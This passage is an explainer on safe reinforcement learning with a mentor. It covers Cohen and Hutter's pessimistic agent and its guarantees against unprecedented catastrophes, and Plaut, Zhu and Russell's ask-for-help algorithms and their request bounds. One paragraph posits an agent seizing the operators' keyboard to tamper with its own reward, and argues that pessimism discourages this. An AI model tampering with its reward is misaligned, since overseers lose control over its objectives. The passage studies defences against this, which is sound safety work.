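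With $\beta=0.99$, the fourth model counts too. The usual route now has a worst-case cost of 1.0, so the agent prefers the shortcut again. Raising $\beta$ doesn't always favour the plan that looked more cautious at a lower $\beta$.

A higher $\beta$ makes the agent more likely to ask for help. To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy according to its beliefs, then calculates what following the mentor would cost if both were right. The mentor acts if this cost is lower than the agent's own worst-case cost by more than a random positive amount, for instance one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The mentor also acts if the agent's worst-case cost is 1, the highest possible.

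If the agent is sure that the mentor would take the shortcut, it compares the shortcut's cost under the model it drew with its own worst-case cost. With $\beta=0.95$, that worst-case cost is 0.4. If the agent draws model 1, the difference is 0.3 and it asks with probability 0.15. If it draws model 3, it does not ask. Over all four models, the probability of asking is about 12 per cent. With $\beta=0.99$, the worst-case cost rises to 0.9 and the probability of asking to about 35 per cent.

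When the mentor takes the shortcut and arrives safely, the agent's belief in model 3 falls, so the agent learns about a risky-looking option without having to choose it. Once its combined belief in the first two models exceeds 0.95, the agent starts taking the shortcut itself.

### What the pessimistic agent guarantees

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's true policy is among the agent's guesses, and that the costs that actually occur stay below 1 by some fixed margin. From this they prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's in the long run and the probability of asking for help approaches zero.

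Both results are weaker than they may sound. The probability of asking the mentor could fall so slowly that the agent keeps asking forever. The comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's present position, so an agent that has crashed a car needs only to do as well as the mentor would after the same crash. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues raises this objection.

A separate theorem about unprecedented events protects against crashes. Let $E$ be any event that has not yet happened, such as an explosion at a chemical plant. Whichever world is true, the list of models includes a copy of it that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then has a cost of 1 forever. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the copy from the original, so the ratio of the agent's beliefs in them stays fixed. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy remains in the set of models that count, and any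 plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case cost of 1. The agent then prefers another plan or, if every plan looks equally bad, asks the mentor.

If $w_E$ is the agent's initial belief in the doomed copy, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

The mentor may still cause the event. The subtraction allows for misleading early observations, which could temporarily lower the agent's belief in the true world and its copy enough for the copy to drop out of the set.

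The designers do not have to describe $E$, or even think of it, but the list of models must include the doomed copy. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory, and by requiring that a program can detect $E$ within similar limits.

Choosing $\beta$ is harder. If $w_E$ is one in a million, $\beta=0.95$ guarantees nothing, and a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta=0.99999999$. Designers who cannot describe the event cannot calculate $w_E$, so they do not know whether their $\beta$ is high enough. Starting with a long period in which only the mentor acts would raise the agent's belief in both the true world and its doomed copy, but would not change the ratio between them.

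The theorem also applies to harmless events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented explosion will avoid any other new event whose doomed copy is at least as probable as the explosion's, including an unprecedented improvement in the plant's yield. It has to wait for the mentor to try such things first.

A related result is that, as $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never does anything the mentor would never do. The agent can still do some things more often than the mentor does, which can improve its performance. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a coin between two actions with costs of 0 and 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. But the theorem also doesn't prevent the agent from often taking a risk that the mentor takes only occasionally.

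Cohen and Hutter also suggest informally, without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its own rewards. An agent might be unsure whether its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction or on the number they type at a keyboard. Seizing the keyboard would look good only if the reward depended on the typed number, so a pessimistic agent that took both possibilities seriously would leave the keyboard alone.

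### Why nobody can run it

Cohen and Hutter describe their agent as an idealisation. It may have to run a huge number of programs on its entire history to update its beliefs, and it plans by considering every possible sequence of actions, observations and costs up to some horizon. With two possible actions, two observations and two costs at each step, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps, and the agent has to evaluate $8^{44}$, or about $5\times10^{39}$, sequences under each model.

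Their algorithm for approximating the agent also appears not to match the agent's definition. By definition, the agent uses the single worst model for an entire plan, but the algorithm selects the worst model again at every step. For the boat's round trip on the lake, the definition gives a cost of 10, while the algorithm, like the rectangular recursion, gives 16. The algorithm is therefore more pessimistic, and the proofs about the agent as defined do not automatically apply to it.

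The theorems also don't establish how fast the agent learns. Cohen and Hutter explain that total regret can't be bounded in fully general environments, because of traps like Hell. Bounding how much an agent loses while learning requires stronger assumptions about the world.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object that Bayesian methods, including Cohen and Hutter's, require that the prior include the true world and that a computer be able to update the beliefs in practice. They replace the list of models with a measure of how similar two inputs are. Suppose a program that reads X-rays is about to call a 3.1-millimetre spot harmless. If a doctor has already called a similar 3-millimetre spot harmless, the program goes ahead. If the largest spot the doctor has called harmless is 1 millimetre,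 the program asks the doctor.

The assumption is *local generalisation*. If two situations are a distance $d$ apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most $Ld$, where $L$ is a constant. This is close to the assumption about the drifting car, except that the program does not need to know $L$. The measure of distance must make the assumption true. Size alone would be a bad measure, for example, if the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 millimetres.

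Similarity alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure regret by how much the agent's total chance of a catastrophe exceeds the mentor's. They prove that if the share of decisions on which the agent asks the mentor shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof relies on many small risks adding up. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1, and the interval is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action. A wrong action then has at most a one-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that makes a million decisions but asks for help only 1,000 times must guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of those, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

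The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. In a small, random share of cases, the agent asks the mentor what to do and learns which policies in the class fit the answers. This limits how many mistakes it makes. The agent also asks whenever its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. This limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number of decisions grows, both the regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help approach zero.

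An agent that does nothing useful can easily avoid catastrophes, so the 2024 paper ended with the question of whether an agent could also achieve good results when errors are irreversible and it gets no second attempt. The 2025 paper shows that it can, under similar assumptions. Its agent and mentor start from the same state and then follow separate trajectories, and the agent's average cost per step approaches the mentor's. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's comparison, this one makes no allowance for an agent that crashes early. Kosoy had earlier reached a comparable result for a finite number of states and hypotheses. Kosoy's agent can even surpass its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

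The algorithm in the 2025 paper may make too many requests to be practical. Ignoring constants, it needs at most $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ requests for $T$ decisions, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation.

| Features | Requests per million decisions, as a share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent |
| 3 | 18 per cent |
| 10 | 53 per cent |
| 100 | 93 per cent |

With ten features, the bound on requests falls to 1 per cent only after the agent has made $10^{44}$ decisions. The actual number of requests could be much lower, but the theory does not guarantee this. A doctor who has to answer every second question from a program may prefer to do the work alone.

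The agent is only about as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each decision has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one within 10,000 decisions, and so does an agent that matches this mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is no such person, it may be better to avoid the application.
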